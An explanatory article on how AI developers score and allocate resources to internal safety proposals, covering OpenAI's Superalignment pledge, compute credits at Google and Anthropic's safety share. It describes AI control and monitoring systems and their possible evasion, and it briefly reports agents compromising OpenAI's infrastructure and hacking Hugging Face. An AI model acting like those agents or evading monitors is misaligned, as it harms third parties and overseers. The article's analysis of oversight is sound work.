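# How AI developers evaluate internal safety proposals and allocate resources to them

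## What is being ranked, and how a ranking works

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to reduce the harm that the companies' own systems might do. These employees have more ideas than the companies will fund. A *safety proposal* is a request from an employee or team for the resources to carry out an idea. The *proposer* usually also supplies the *benefit estimate*, a forecast of how much expected harm the work will prevent. An *allocator* (a manager, a committee, sometimes a chief executive) decides which proposals go ahead. As in a grant competition, the people who forecast the benefit are usually the ones who want the money. Choosing well is harder than in most grant competitions because hardly anyone finds out afterwards whether the forecast was right.

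### What a proposer asks for

Most proposals need staff and compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train, test and run AI models. Some need access to an unreleased model or its inner workings, which companies guard closely. Some require the company to delay a product or give up a feature that customers would like.

A better monitoring system is perhaps the easiest proposal to picture. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screened every action before an agent could carry it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about 21,000. Improving such a system takes engineers and compute for the extra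 checks. Slower checks also slow everyone else's work a little, because agents can't act until the screening is done.

Other monitoring systems read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the case for this in a 2026 interview, which appears in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. OpenAI trains the final answer to be polite and helpful but does not train the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may reveal motives that the answer would hide. Pachocki's worry was that a company which showed the reasoning to customers would sooner or later have to train it for good manners too, and would then lose the evidence. OpenAI therefore hid the reasoning from users, after what Pachocki called some internal discussion. The price was a product feature, which no compute budget would record.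 (Hiding the reasoning also makes the model harder for competitors to copy, a commercial advantage that Pachocki says he had not thought of at first.)

A second team might want to develop a new way to read a model's internals. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the numbers that pass through a model while it computes and try to work out what they represent. Pachocki sees the same attraction here as in written reasoning, since nobody has trained the numbers to look good to an inspector, but written reasoning has the large advantage of being in English. A third team might want cleaner training data, out of concern for how a model acts and which values it falls back on in a situation unlike anything it trained on. Pachocki said OpenAI was investing heavily in tracing those values to the pre-training data, the large body of text from which a model first learns.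 Filtering that text is cheap if the team does it before a training run starts and very expensive if the company has to repeat the run.

Compute, salaries and waiting time are measured in different units, so they cannot be added directly. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, suggests one common unit in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). The unit is how fast the developer moves towards its goals, relative to how fast it would move if it ignored the danger from its own AI's actions. One safety measure might then be equivalent to a 20% slowdown of all the developer's resources, both labour and chips. This unit is rough, but it lets an allocator compare a request for chips with a request for a month's delay.

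### How much in total, and which proposals

The resources a proposal receives depend on how much the company gives safety work in total and which proposals get a share. The same executive may make both decisions in one meeting, but they are worth distinguishing because an error in the estimates causes different problems in each.

Anthropic has disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, as Soni reported. That figure alone does not show how the company decided on the allocation. Executives may have set aside a pool for safety and let teams compete for shares of it. Or safety proposals may have competed one by one against every other use of the chips, in which case 6% is the combined share of the proposals that won.

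If every safety team doubles its benefit estimates, allocations within a fixed safety pool don't change, because the proposals stay in the same order. In an open competition with product work, safety gains chips, at least until the allocator notices and starts to discount safety teams' estimates. If only one team doubles its estimates, the harm is greater inside the pool, because that team displaces a better safety project and the loss doesn't show in the total allocated to safety.

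Developers revisit both decisions often. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter. A team whose project needed a year of computing could therefore expect to defend it several times.

### The basic score

The textbook way to rank proposals of this kind is by expected benefit per unit of cost:

score = (probability of success × harm averted if the work succeeds) ÷ cost

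The numerator is the estimated benefit, or "harm averted". It counts only harm that would have happened without the work, so a proposer should leave out anything that other measures would have caught. This is hard because proposals overlap. A monitor that stops a dangerous action and a data filter that makes a model less inclined to attempt it partly protect against the same event, so once the company has funded one, the other is worth less.

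Three invented proposals show the arithmetic. A is a better monitoring system, B a new way of reading a model's internals, and C cleaner training data. They cost the same, and the company has room for one. The proposers put the benefits at 30, 40 and 25, in arbitrary units of expected harm. They might have reached those figures like this:

| Proposal | Probability of success | Harm averted if it succeeds | Benefit estimate |
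|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitoring | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| B, model internals | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| C, training data | 50% | 50 | 25 |

When costs are equal, dividing by cost doesn't change the ranking, and an allocator who follows the raw ranking funds B. If C cost half as much as the others, its score would be equivalent to 50 and it would rank first. A team can therefore gain as much by finding a cheaper way to do the same work as by finding a more powerful idea.

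B's lead depends on the estimate that it has a one-in-five chance of a very large success. If the true chance is below 15%, B is worth less than A, and few people could tell a 20% chance from a 14% chance for a research method that nobody has tried. The raw ranking does not adjust for the 40 being less certain than the 30, and correcting for the uncertainty in each figure can change the order.

### Why nobody sees the benefit

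A company can see what a safety proposal costs, but the benefit is an incident that doesn't happen. Suppose a measure halves the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%, which would be an excellent result. Over ten years, the chance of having no incident rises from 82% to 90%. A decade without an incident is likely either way, so it is almost no evidence that the money was well spent.

Much of the harm that safety teams worry about would also come from future models more capable than any that exist when the allocator has to choose. Estimating the benefit of monitoring therefore means partly guessing how well those models will evade monitors. One reader raised this concern in a reply to the Redwood Research essay, arguing that many monitors have weak points an AI could attack, and that as AIs get better at hacking, much of the gains from cheap safety techniques might disappear.

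When a harm doesn't occur, it is hard to tell why. The monitor, the filtered data or a cautious engineer may have prevented it, or it might not have happened anyway. Even Anthropic's 21,000 blocked decisions are weak evidence of benefit, because the count doesn't show how many of the blocked actions would have done any damage, and a more sensitive monitor would have blocked more. An allocator can observe only substitutes for the benefit (blocks, test results, finished papers) and the judgement of the people who proposed the work.

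### When developers do rank by safety per unit of cost

Companies don't have to rank proposals this way, and Shlegeris wrote the Redwood Research essay to work out when they would. He starts from what he calls the safety-usefulness tradeoff model, in which a developer wants its AI to be both safe and useful, often has to give up some of one to get more of the other, and will give up only so much usefulness. Someone who wants more safety can either invent techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss. Both approaches help only if the developer chooses the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost, and Shlegeris describes two situations in which it does.

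In one, the developer completely shares the proposer's values and beliefs but is in a hurry. It may have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. Such a developer doesn't have time for every precaution, so it chooses the ones that reduce risk most for the least delay. It can disagree with the proposer only about facts, which makes evidence valuable. If it learns how likely its models are to scheme, or secretly work against it, it can better judge how much to risk by holding back. Shlegeris also concludes that if extra progress is worth less and less to the developer, anything that makes it more capable leads it to spend more on safety. He expects this effect to be weaker in practice than in theory, because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, gossip and hacking.

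In the other situation, the developer cares much less about the risk than the proposer does, but the proposer has some leverage over it, as when valuable employees threaten to quit. The simplest settlement is for the company to accept changes up to a fixed total cost and let the employees choose which. They will choose whatever they believe gives the most safety for that cost, and since they work there, they are well placed to know what to ask for and to notice if the company does not deliver. In the example, B would still get the slot even if management thought it would avert no harm, because management agreed only to the total cost and left the choice of changes to the employees.

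Under that bargain, a company that has capped its costs has little reason to check whether B is really worth 40, a weakness the essay does not dwell on. That leaves the employees alone to catch an inflated estimate, and some of them proposed the project.

### When the ranking follows something else

Shlegeris argues that the model fails when the pressure for safety comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the proposer's. The company then tries to satisfy those people while giving up as little as it can. If employees with half-formed opinions are complaining, it picks the measure that calms them with the least harm to the product. If outside risk assessors have to justify themselves to an important audience, they concentrate on what they can justify to it, and so does the company. Legislators have to choose measures in advance and consider what an inspector can verify, while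 company lobbyists try to influence the text.

In theory, a law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover at some percentage would fix this. Companies could meet the cap in the cheapest way, so they would again choose safety measures by how much each reduces risk for its cost. Shlegeris doesn't expect such a law. He thinks the real risk will be 10% or 20% a year, and that a regulator who believed this would find it insane and respond with something far more drastic than a cap. If a law did set a threshold and a company reported meeting it, he would doubt the company's risk assessment before he doubted the threshold. His argument depends on his high estimate of the risk, and a reader whose estimate is much lower has less reason to rule out a cap.

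Outside pressure changes the result in the example. The monitoring team can publish a count of blocked actions, which a journalist or a minister will understand at once. Perhaps a few hundred people can judge the findings of the team that studies model internals. A company that wants to be seen to act funds A because it is easier to explain, and gives up 10 units of benefit on the stated estimates. Shlegeris calls the relevant factor political feasibility. It depends partly on the cost to the company, but may depend more on how easy the request is to understand, who happens to like it and how easily anyone can verify it.

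The legible project is not always the worse one. A half-hearted company will find it harder to fake a measure that outsiders can check. Shlegeris gives this as a reason for his interest in AI control, which covers techniques for keeping an AI from doing harm even if it is trying to. Outsiders can test those techniques more reliably than they can test whether a model has good values. A may also have been the better choice if B's 40 was inflated, even though the company chose A for its publicity value.

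No one knows how often each situation occurs inside real companies. Shlegeris reasons from cases and offers no data. He expects both situations to occur and thinks the one in which the model fails is plausibly more important.

### What is public about the actual procedure

OpenAI's leaders have discussed priorities more than once, always in general terms. In the interview from The Transcript Desk, Pachocki said that the company explicitly budgets a large block of compute for its most scalable methods, the ones it thinks contribute most to general model intelligence. He conceded that this is not always the most efficient use of the chips, since the same compute could slightly speed up many smaller projects. But he sees a risk that dividing its effort this way would make the company fail at the things that matter most. To set priorities, he and his colleagues consider whether they understand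 a method, whether it will scale, and whether they can build on it later.

Those are sensible questions, but they do not amount to the basic score. They touch on the probability of success and how long the benefit will last. They leave out harm, which is natural, since Pachocki was describing research in general and not safety proposals. Of the three proposals, they might well favour A, at least if the monitoring team reads written reasoning, because Pachocki argues that as models reason at greater length, there is more material for supervising them. In its summary of a separate conversation with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, the site CEO Interviews reports that he described the company's research as a meritocracy with steering from the top. That description fits almost any procedure, including the one reported in the press, in which researchers apply for computing credits.

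Anthropic has been more open about totals. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposed that frontier developers publish how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Such figures bear on how much compute safety work gets in total, but they don't explain how one safety proposal is chosen over another.

No AI developer is known to have published a method for scoring safety proposals, whether a formula, a set of weights, or a worked example of a proposal that won and one that lost. This is more certain for OpenAI, whose research leaders have discussed their priorities at length, than for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, either of which may have described a method somewhere less prominent. Companies may well use such scores privately. Until one of them publishes its method, outsiders can use the basic score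 to judge companies' choices but can't tell how closely companies follow it.

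## What case reports show about who gets resources

Most of what outsiders know about how developers choose between proposals comes from journalists, former employees and occasional company announcements. The best-documented case is at OpenAI, which publicly promised compute for safety research in 2023. People who knew the team involved later told a reporter that it never received the compute.

### The Superalignment pledge

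In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI launched a new team and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to its work. The team was to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to follow human intent, for systems much smarter than people. OpenAI conceded that it had no way of controlling such a system and gave itself four years to find one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

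This team needed chips more than most teams did because it planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on a vast amount of compute. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods would detect them.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team ten months later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said its quarterly compute budget never came close to 20%. Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some work,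 including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips.

On this account, the team had to ask executives for chips each quarter and get each request approved. OpenAI never set up a pool of chips for safety work that the team could divide among its own ideas.

The team's standing with those executives got worse in November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that compute became harder to get after that. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, losing Sutskever explains less of the shortage,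 because it existed even while he, a co-founder, was arguing for the team. Nobody in Kahn's account describes executives comparing estimates of harm averted.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and made the complaint in public. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs.

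OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike on X, and Kahn took their reply to mean that OpenAI would do much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. A more charitable reading of the refusals, then, is that executives may have believed chips would improve safety more if used to test the next model than to work on controlling a superintelligence that nobody had built. But Altman and Brockman wrote their reply after Leike had resigned, so it is weak evidence of how executives reasoned when they received the requests.

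### Why nobody could check the pledge

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on terms it never defined, including the timing. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year (an invented figure). If the promise meant 20% of that each year, the team would get 20 units a year. If it meant 5% each year, the team would get 5. If OpenAI's total compute then doubled to 200 units in the second year, the team would be due 10% of that year's compute on the first reading and 2.5% on the second. An actual share of 3% would fall far short of the promise on the first reading and slightly exceed it on the second. And if OpenAI could provide most of the compute at the end of the period, nobody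 could call the promise broken before July 2027.

"Secured" is also unclear. It might cover only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also those it had ordered or that a cloud company had agreed to supply. OpenAI gave no total in the post, so outsiders couldn't calculate how much computing power the 20% represented.

OpenAI's post is unclear about who was to receive the compute. In the opening summary, OpenAI dedicates it to "this effort", right after announcing the new team. Further down, OpenAI dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", calls the team its chief research bet, and says it expects many other teams to contribute. It describes the new team's work as additional to its existing safety work, which includes work on current models such as ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation.

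A year later OpenAI defined the commitment more broadly. In July 2024 the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*, sent to Altman by five senators, asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, or, failing that, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported. According to the letter, OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this on X on 1 August, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" and did not mention what the company had secured by July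 2023.

Leaving out the date makes the promise bigger, because any chips OpenAI acquired after July 2023 would count towards the total. Including all safety work makes the promise much easier to keep, because OpenAI can count the work it was doing for ChatGPT anyway. The 2023 post partly supports this broader count, since OpenAI did expect many teams to share the work. But the post treated ordinary product safety as separate, so it doesn't support counting that.

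In a footnote to the same post, OpenAI said that solving the problem would mean producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. A similar footnote about the compute, stating the total secured, a minimum for each year and which projects counted, would have let the team check every quarter whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

### Computing credits at OpenAI

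*OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times story carried by the Irish Times, covers the rest of OpenAI's research and draws on ten current and former employees. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project. Several people close to the company said that executives had often refused researchers who did not work on large language models, the type of model behind ChatGPT, or had given them too little to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after a new Google model beat OpenAI's on independent tests.

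A grant that is too small can be worse than a refusal. An experiment that needs 100 chips for a month may show nothing on 30. The company has then used the chips, and the researcher has only a failed experiment to present at the next round. If ten such projects apply and there are 300 chips, an allocator learns more by fully funding three of them than by giving each one 30, although the other seven researchers will be angry.

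Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the employees' description. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment and included hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves. His claim doesn't quite contradict the complaints, because years of work on better language models could count as long-term research, and some of the projects could be getting too few chips to be useful. Chen gave no breakdown by project, and the critics didn't say how many refusals there had been.

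Jerry Tworek's case is more informative because its sources give a scientific reason for the refusal. Tworek had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and wanted to work on continuous learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to Tworek said the company's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years at OpenAI.

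In terms of the basic score, the two men seem to have disagreed about the probability of success. Tworek might have put it at 40% and Pachocki at 5% (again, invented figures). Both could be honest, and the experiment that would settle the matter needs the compute they were arguing about. Pachocki also wasn't neutral, because as chief scientist he was responsible for the research programme that would have had to give up the chips.

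Most of these were not safety projects. The closest example in the Financial Times story is the work of Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy and left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, but they did not say that anyone had refused her compute. The story is therefore decent evidence of how OpenAI divides chips among research projects, but only indirect evidence about safety proposals. A monitoring project might do better than Sora did because it is about language models. Superalignment was more like the "blue-sky" research that one source called quite tough to pursue at the company.

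### Google

Google used to allocate some of its chips through a market. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by the Los Angeles Times, describes the system at Google Brain, one of the company's two AI labs until 2023. Researchers received credits to buy chip time at a price that changed with demand. Some pooled their credits and ran experiments on a colleague's share while the colleague was asleep or on holiday. Researchers with enough credits, whether their own or their colleagues', could try an idea that no executive believed in.

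In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. According to Andrew Dai, a former researcher at the lab, individual researchers still have a pool of compute, but it is tight whenever the company is training a large model. In 2024 one such run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work as a result.

Dai photographed a board game and asked Gemini, Google's main model, who was winning, but it could not tell. He wanted to build AI that understood images better, discussed the idea with colleagues, concluded that he would never get the compute, and left to found a company. His project was never refused, so a count of rejected requests would miss it. Dai also said that researchers who want more chips often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders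 find those easier to justify. Researchers therefore drop or reshape some proposals to suit what they think the allocator wants before the allocator ranks any.

Merit was not always the reason for an offer of chips, either. Anna Goldie, another former DeepMind researcher, said that the company offered her more computing power when she was about to leave and start a company. This is the kind of leverage that Shlegeris had in mind when he wrote of valuable employees who threaten to quit, and at Google it got a response. It may work less well for people without outside backers. (Goldie's start-up raised $335 million.)

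Google told Bloomberg it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to the most important priorities, balancing the needs of today's customers against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said leaders focus on making sure DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. Neither statement explains how safety work competes with other work for resources. Hardly anyone in the Bloomberg story was seeking compute for safety. Perhaps the closest was Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models. McGrath said some researchers at top labs work on language models against their own interests because that work brings compute and promotion, while those who refuse it get no chips.

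According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move a team of roughly 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation in early September. The move would put them closer to lobbying and public policy. Some inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. The worry is reasonable, since a manager who deals with governments has more reason than a research manager to prefer safety work that a minister will understand, but it was a prediction made before the move had happened.

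### Anthropic's reassignments in 2026

Anthropic's best-known decision, by contrast, moved staff to safety work, and the company announced it itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out a plan for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that handle pre-training, reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which the model learns from rewards) and inference (running the finished model). More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were to follow.

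Anthropic delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that OpenAI announced a similar step for its next flagship model on the same day.

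METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. The true loss is probably smaller, because only the pre-training of one model had to wait and most of the company's other research could continue. Investors do not seem to have minded, as Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for eleven days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

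News reports of the essay name the kinds of work that received people and the teams that lost them. They don't describe any ranking of projects within alignment or monitoring, or mention any rejected proposals. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reported that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it operates) from theft and to improve its alignment. Mathur lists some of this work, including highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, better pre-training data, and in-house replacements for other companies' software. Several of these are far more useful if they are ready before the training run starts. A secure cluster, for instance, can't protect weights that someone has already stolen. This suggests that timing partly determined which work got resources. The basic score leaves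 timing out unless the proposer builds the deadline into the estimate of harm averted.

Some of the work would also have appealed to a company with no interest in safety. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it plans to move more research into secure environments to protect its commercially valuable algorithmic secrets. Publicity was also part of the purpose. Amodei calls the voluntary steps a "demonstration of our belief" in the legislation he proposes, and he argues that when one company is known for a responsible practice, job candidates push its rivals to copy it. This gives a company a reason to favour measures that outsiders can see, such as a delay with a stated date.

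### What a refusal is evidence of

It is fairly certain that OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests. Half a dozen people said so, Leike described the shortage under his own name, and OpenAI did not deny it when Kahn gave it the chance. There is less evidence behind the Google accounts, but the people who gave them spoke on the record.

Many of these witnesses had left, though, and some had founded companies that appeal to recruits partly because compute is hard to get elsewhere. Those who stay have reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs, or shares that OpenAI could at the time claw back from former employees who criticised it. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers over their contacts with an outsider. So the public hears about refusals mainly from people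 unhappy enough to leave, and about generous allocations from chief executives.

Even a complete list of refusals would not show that a company chose badly. If ten teams apply and there are chips for three, seven will be refused even if the ranking is perfect. The company chose badly if the best project it refused was better than the worst one it funded, and nobody outside the company has compared the two. In the example of the three proposals, a company looking for good publicity passed over the research on model internals. That team would sincerely tell a reporter that a better project had lost, whether its estimate of 40 was accurate or twice the true figure.

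More chips might not have helped the refused project, either. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in 2026, doesn't think a lack of resources is holding alignment back. "We don't know how", Robinson said in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, calling alignment a science problem, not an engineering problem. If that is right, the Superalignment team could have had its full 20% and still failed. But scientists often learn how to do something by running experiments, and the ones this team had in mind needed chips.

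People whose ideas are refused can sometimes try them elsewhere. Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 because he believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier and that Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training. By 2026 reinforcement learning was important enough at Anthropic that its team was one of the main sources of staff for the company's safety work. This is only one success, and newspapers are more likely to interview people whose ideas succeeded than people whose ideas failed. But Antonoglou, Dai and Goldie could all take their plans to investors and get chips that way. The team with a better way to monitor Anthropic's agents can't do that, because the agents and the records of what they do belong to Anthropic.

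## Measuring and reserving a share of compute for safety

To know how much a developer devotes to safety overall, outsiders need a reliable figure for its *safety share*, the fraction of its compute or staff that it counts as going to safety. Individual refusals and reassignments don't reveal this. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026, but they measured different things. Several researchers have proposed that governments require a minimum share, which would give companies a reason to define safety work broadly.

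### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic took its sample between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Safety work accounted for 6% of all the compute that Anthropic used for AI research that week, and about 12% of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. The article gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what the company counts as safety work.

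The 6% figure is safety's share of compute for all research, including the research carried out by AI, where safety's share was 12%. If AI carried out a quarter of all research, measured by compute (an invented figure), safety's share of the rest must have been 4%, because a quarter of 12 plus three quarters of 4 is 6. AI can't have carried out much more than half, because the overall share would then have been above 6% even if humans had used no compute for safety.

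Some press reports misstated these figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported the 12% as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is only one kind of safety work, and the percentages apply to research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If serving customers took half of Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the company's total.

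Anthropic calls its figures conservative. As Soni reported, it counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Suppose 6 of every 100 units of research compute went to work that was mainly about safety, and another 4 to work that served both aims equally. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share is 6%. Splitting the mixed work evenly would give 8%, and a company that wanted to look good could count all of it as safety work and report 10%.

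The rule settles only exact ties. Someone still has to judge whether a project is closer to 50% or 60% safety, and under an all-or-nothing rule that judgement determines whether all of the project counts or none of it.

A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of compute and other research uses 94. If a large training run then adds another 100 units, the safety share falls from 6% to 3%, even though every safety team still has the same chips. When the run ends, the share returns to 6%. Anthropic has suggested that developers publish such measurements regularly, which would help with this problem.

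Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). An inspector can check how many chips ran and for how long, but can't as easily check what they were used for. Compute is also an incomplete measure of safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. For example, a researcher who spends three months working out whether a model's safety tests could have missed something may use hardly any chips.

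Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check figures like these. It also expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's best-documented figure is the cost of a monitoring system. In July 2026 its agents compromised its research infrastructure and hacked the systems of the start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident. The company then expanded its monitoring, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the result. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff,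 who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The effect on the company's total compute depends on how much of it is monitored. If OpenAI monitored 30 of every 100 units, the monitoring would add 6 units, compared with 1 unit if it monitored only 5. In August, the company required the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tool use by models at least as capable as its model Sol, and for all tool use by a stronger model, Astra.

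OpenAI has also given a figure of 5–10% for the compute it moved to safety. This figure describes a change, so readers can't work out safety's final share of compute without knowing its starting share. For example, the final share would be 7–12% if it started at 2%, but 20–25% if it started at 15%.

These percentages therefore shouldn't be ranked against each other. Anthropic's 6% is the share of research compute it spent on safety in one week, OpenAI's 20% is the overhead of running one safeguard, and OpenAI's 5–10% is the size of a transfer of compute to safety. A single developer could spend 6% of its research compute on safety, have a 20% overhead on the inference it monitors, and have moved 5% of its compute to safety since the spring.

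OpenAI has a fourth measure, staff time. Its autumn update, *Research acceleration*, reports that the company's documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase in any of its major research areas. The rise came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved over from other work. The update's summary gives no starting level, so the 77% has the same weakness as the 5–10%. Better documentation could also explain part of the rise.

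In the same update, OpenAI reported asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Taken at face value, these answers imply that the researchers valued 30% of their compute about as much as 40% of their headcount. Measuring safety's share of resources by headcount may therefore overstate what a safety team can do if it is short of compute.

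### Counts made from outside

Rather than rely on the companies, some outsiders have counted people and papers. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies, or about 3%. The companies dispute the count, and the disagreement could be honest, because job titles don't always show who works on safety. An engineer who builds the system that screens agents' actions may have a title that mentions only infrastructure. If the count missed 100 such people, the true share would be above 4%. The count could also be too high, because some people with "safety" in their titles work on ordinary product rules.

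A headcount also counts each person equally. It would have shown OpenAI's Superalignment team at full strength throughout the months when, its members say, executives kept turning down its requests for chips.

Lennart Finke classified publications by title. Titles are public, so anyone can repeat the classification, but a title is weak evidence of the work's purpose. A paper about getting models to follow instructions might be alignment research or product development, and is often both. Counting papers also gives a short note the same weight as a year's work by ten people.

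The more serious objection is that companies choose what to publish. Suppose a company has 40 safety projects and 360 capability projects. It publishes 30 of the safety results because they help its reputation, but only 30 of the capability results because the rest are trade secrets. Safety then makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects. Conversely, this measure would understate the safety work of a company that kept its safety findings private for security reasons.

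### How a safety share can double with no new work

All of these measures are open to *relabelling*, which means counting work as safety work although the company would have done it anyway for other reasons. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of research compute. Each year it uses 60 for research into controlling its models and another 60 to test whether its chatbot leaks one business customer's data to another. It would run the leak tests anyway, because business customers won't sign a contract without them. In the first year, the company counts these tests as product work. In the second, it counts them as safety work because leaking data is a harm. Its reported safety share rises from 6% to 12%, although it uses its compute in the same way.

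| Use of compute | Units in both years | First-year label | Second-year label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling models | 60 | Safety | Safety |
| Tests for data leaks | 60 | Product | Safety |
| All other research | 880 | Capability or product | Capability or product |
| **Reported safety share** | | **6%** | **12%** |

The share has doubled and every chip is doing what it did before. Nobody has lied, either, since data leaks do harm people.

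The harm comes if the company or a regulator later sets a target. If the target is 10%, this company can cut its research on controlling models from 60 units to 40, give the other 20 to capability research, and still report 10%. It would meet the target even though real safety research had fallen by a third. Widening a definition after making a promise has a similar effect, as when OpenAI said that its 20% pledge covered safety work across the whole company.

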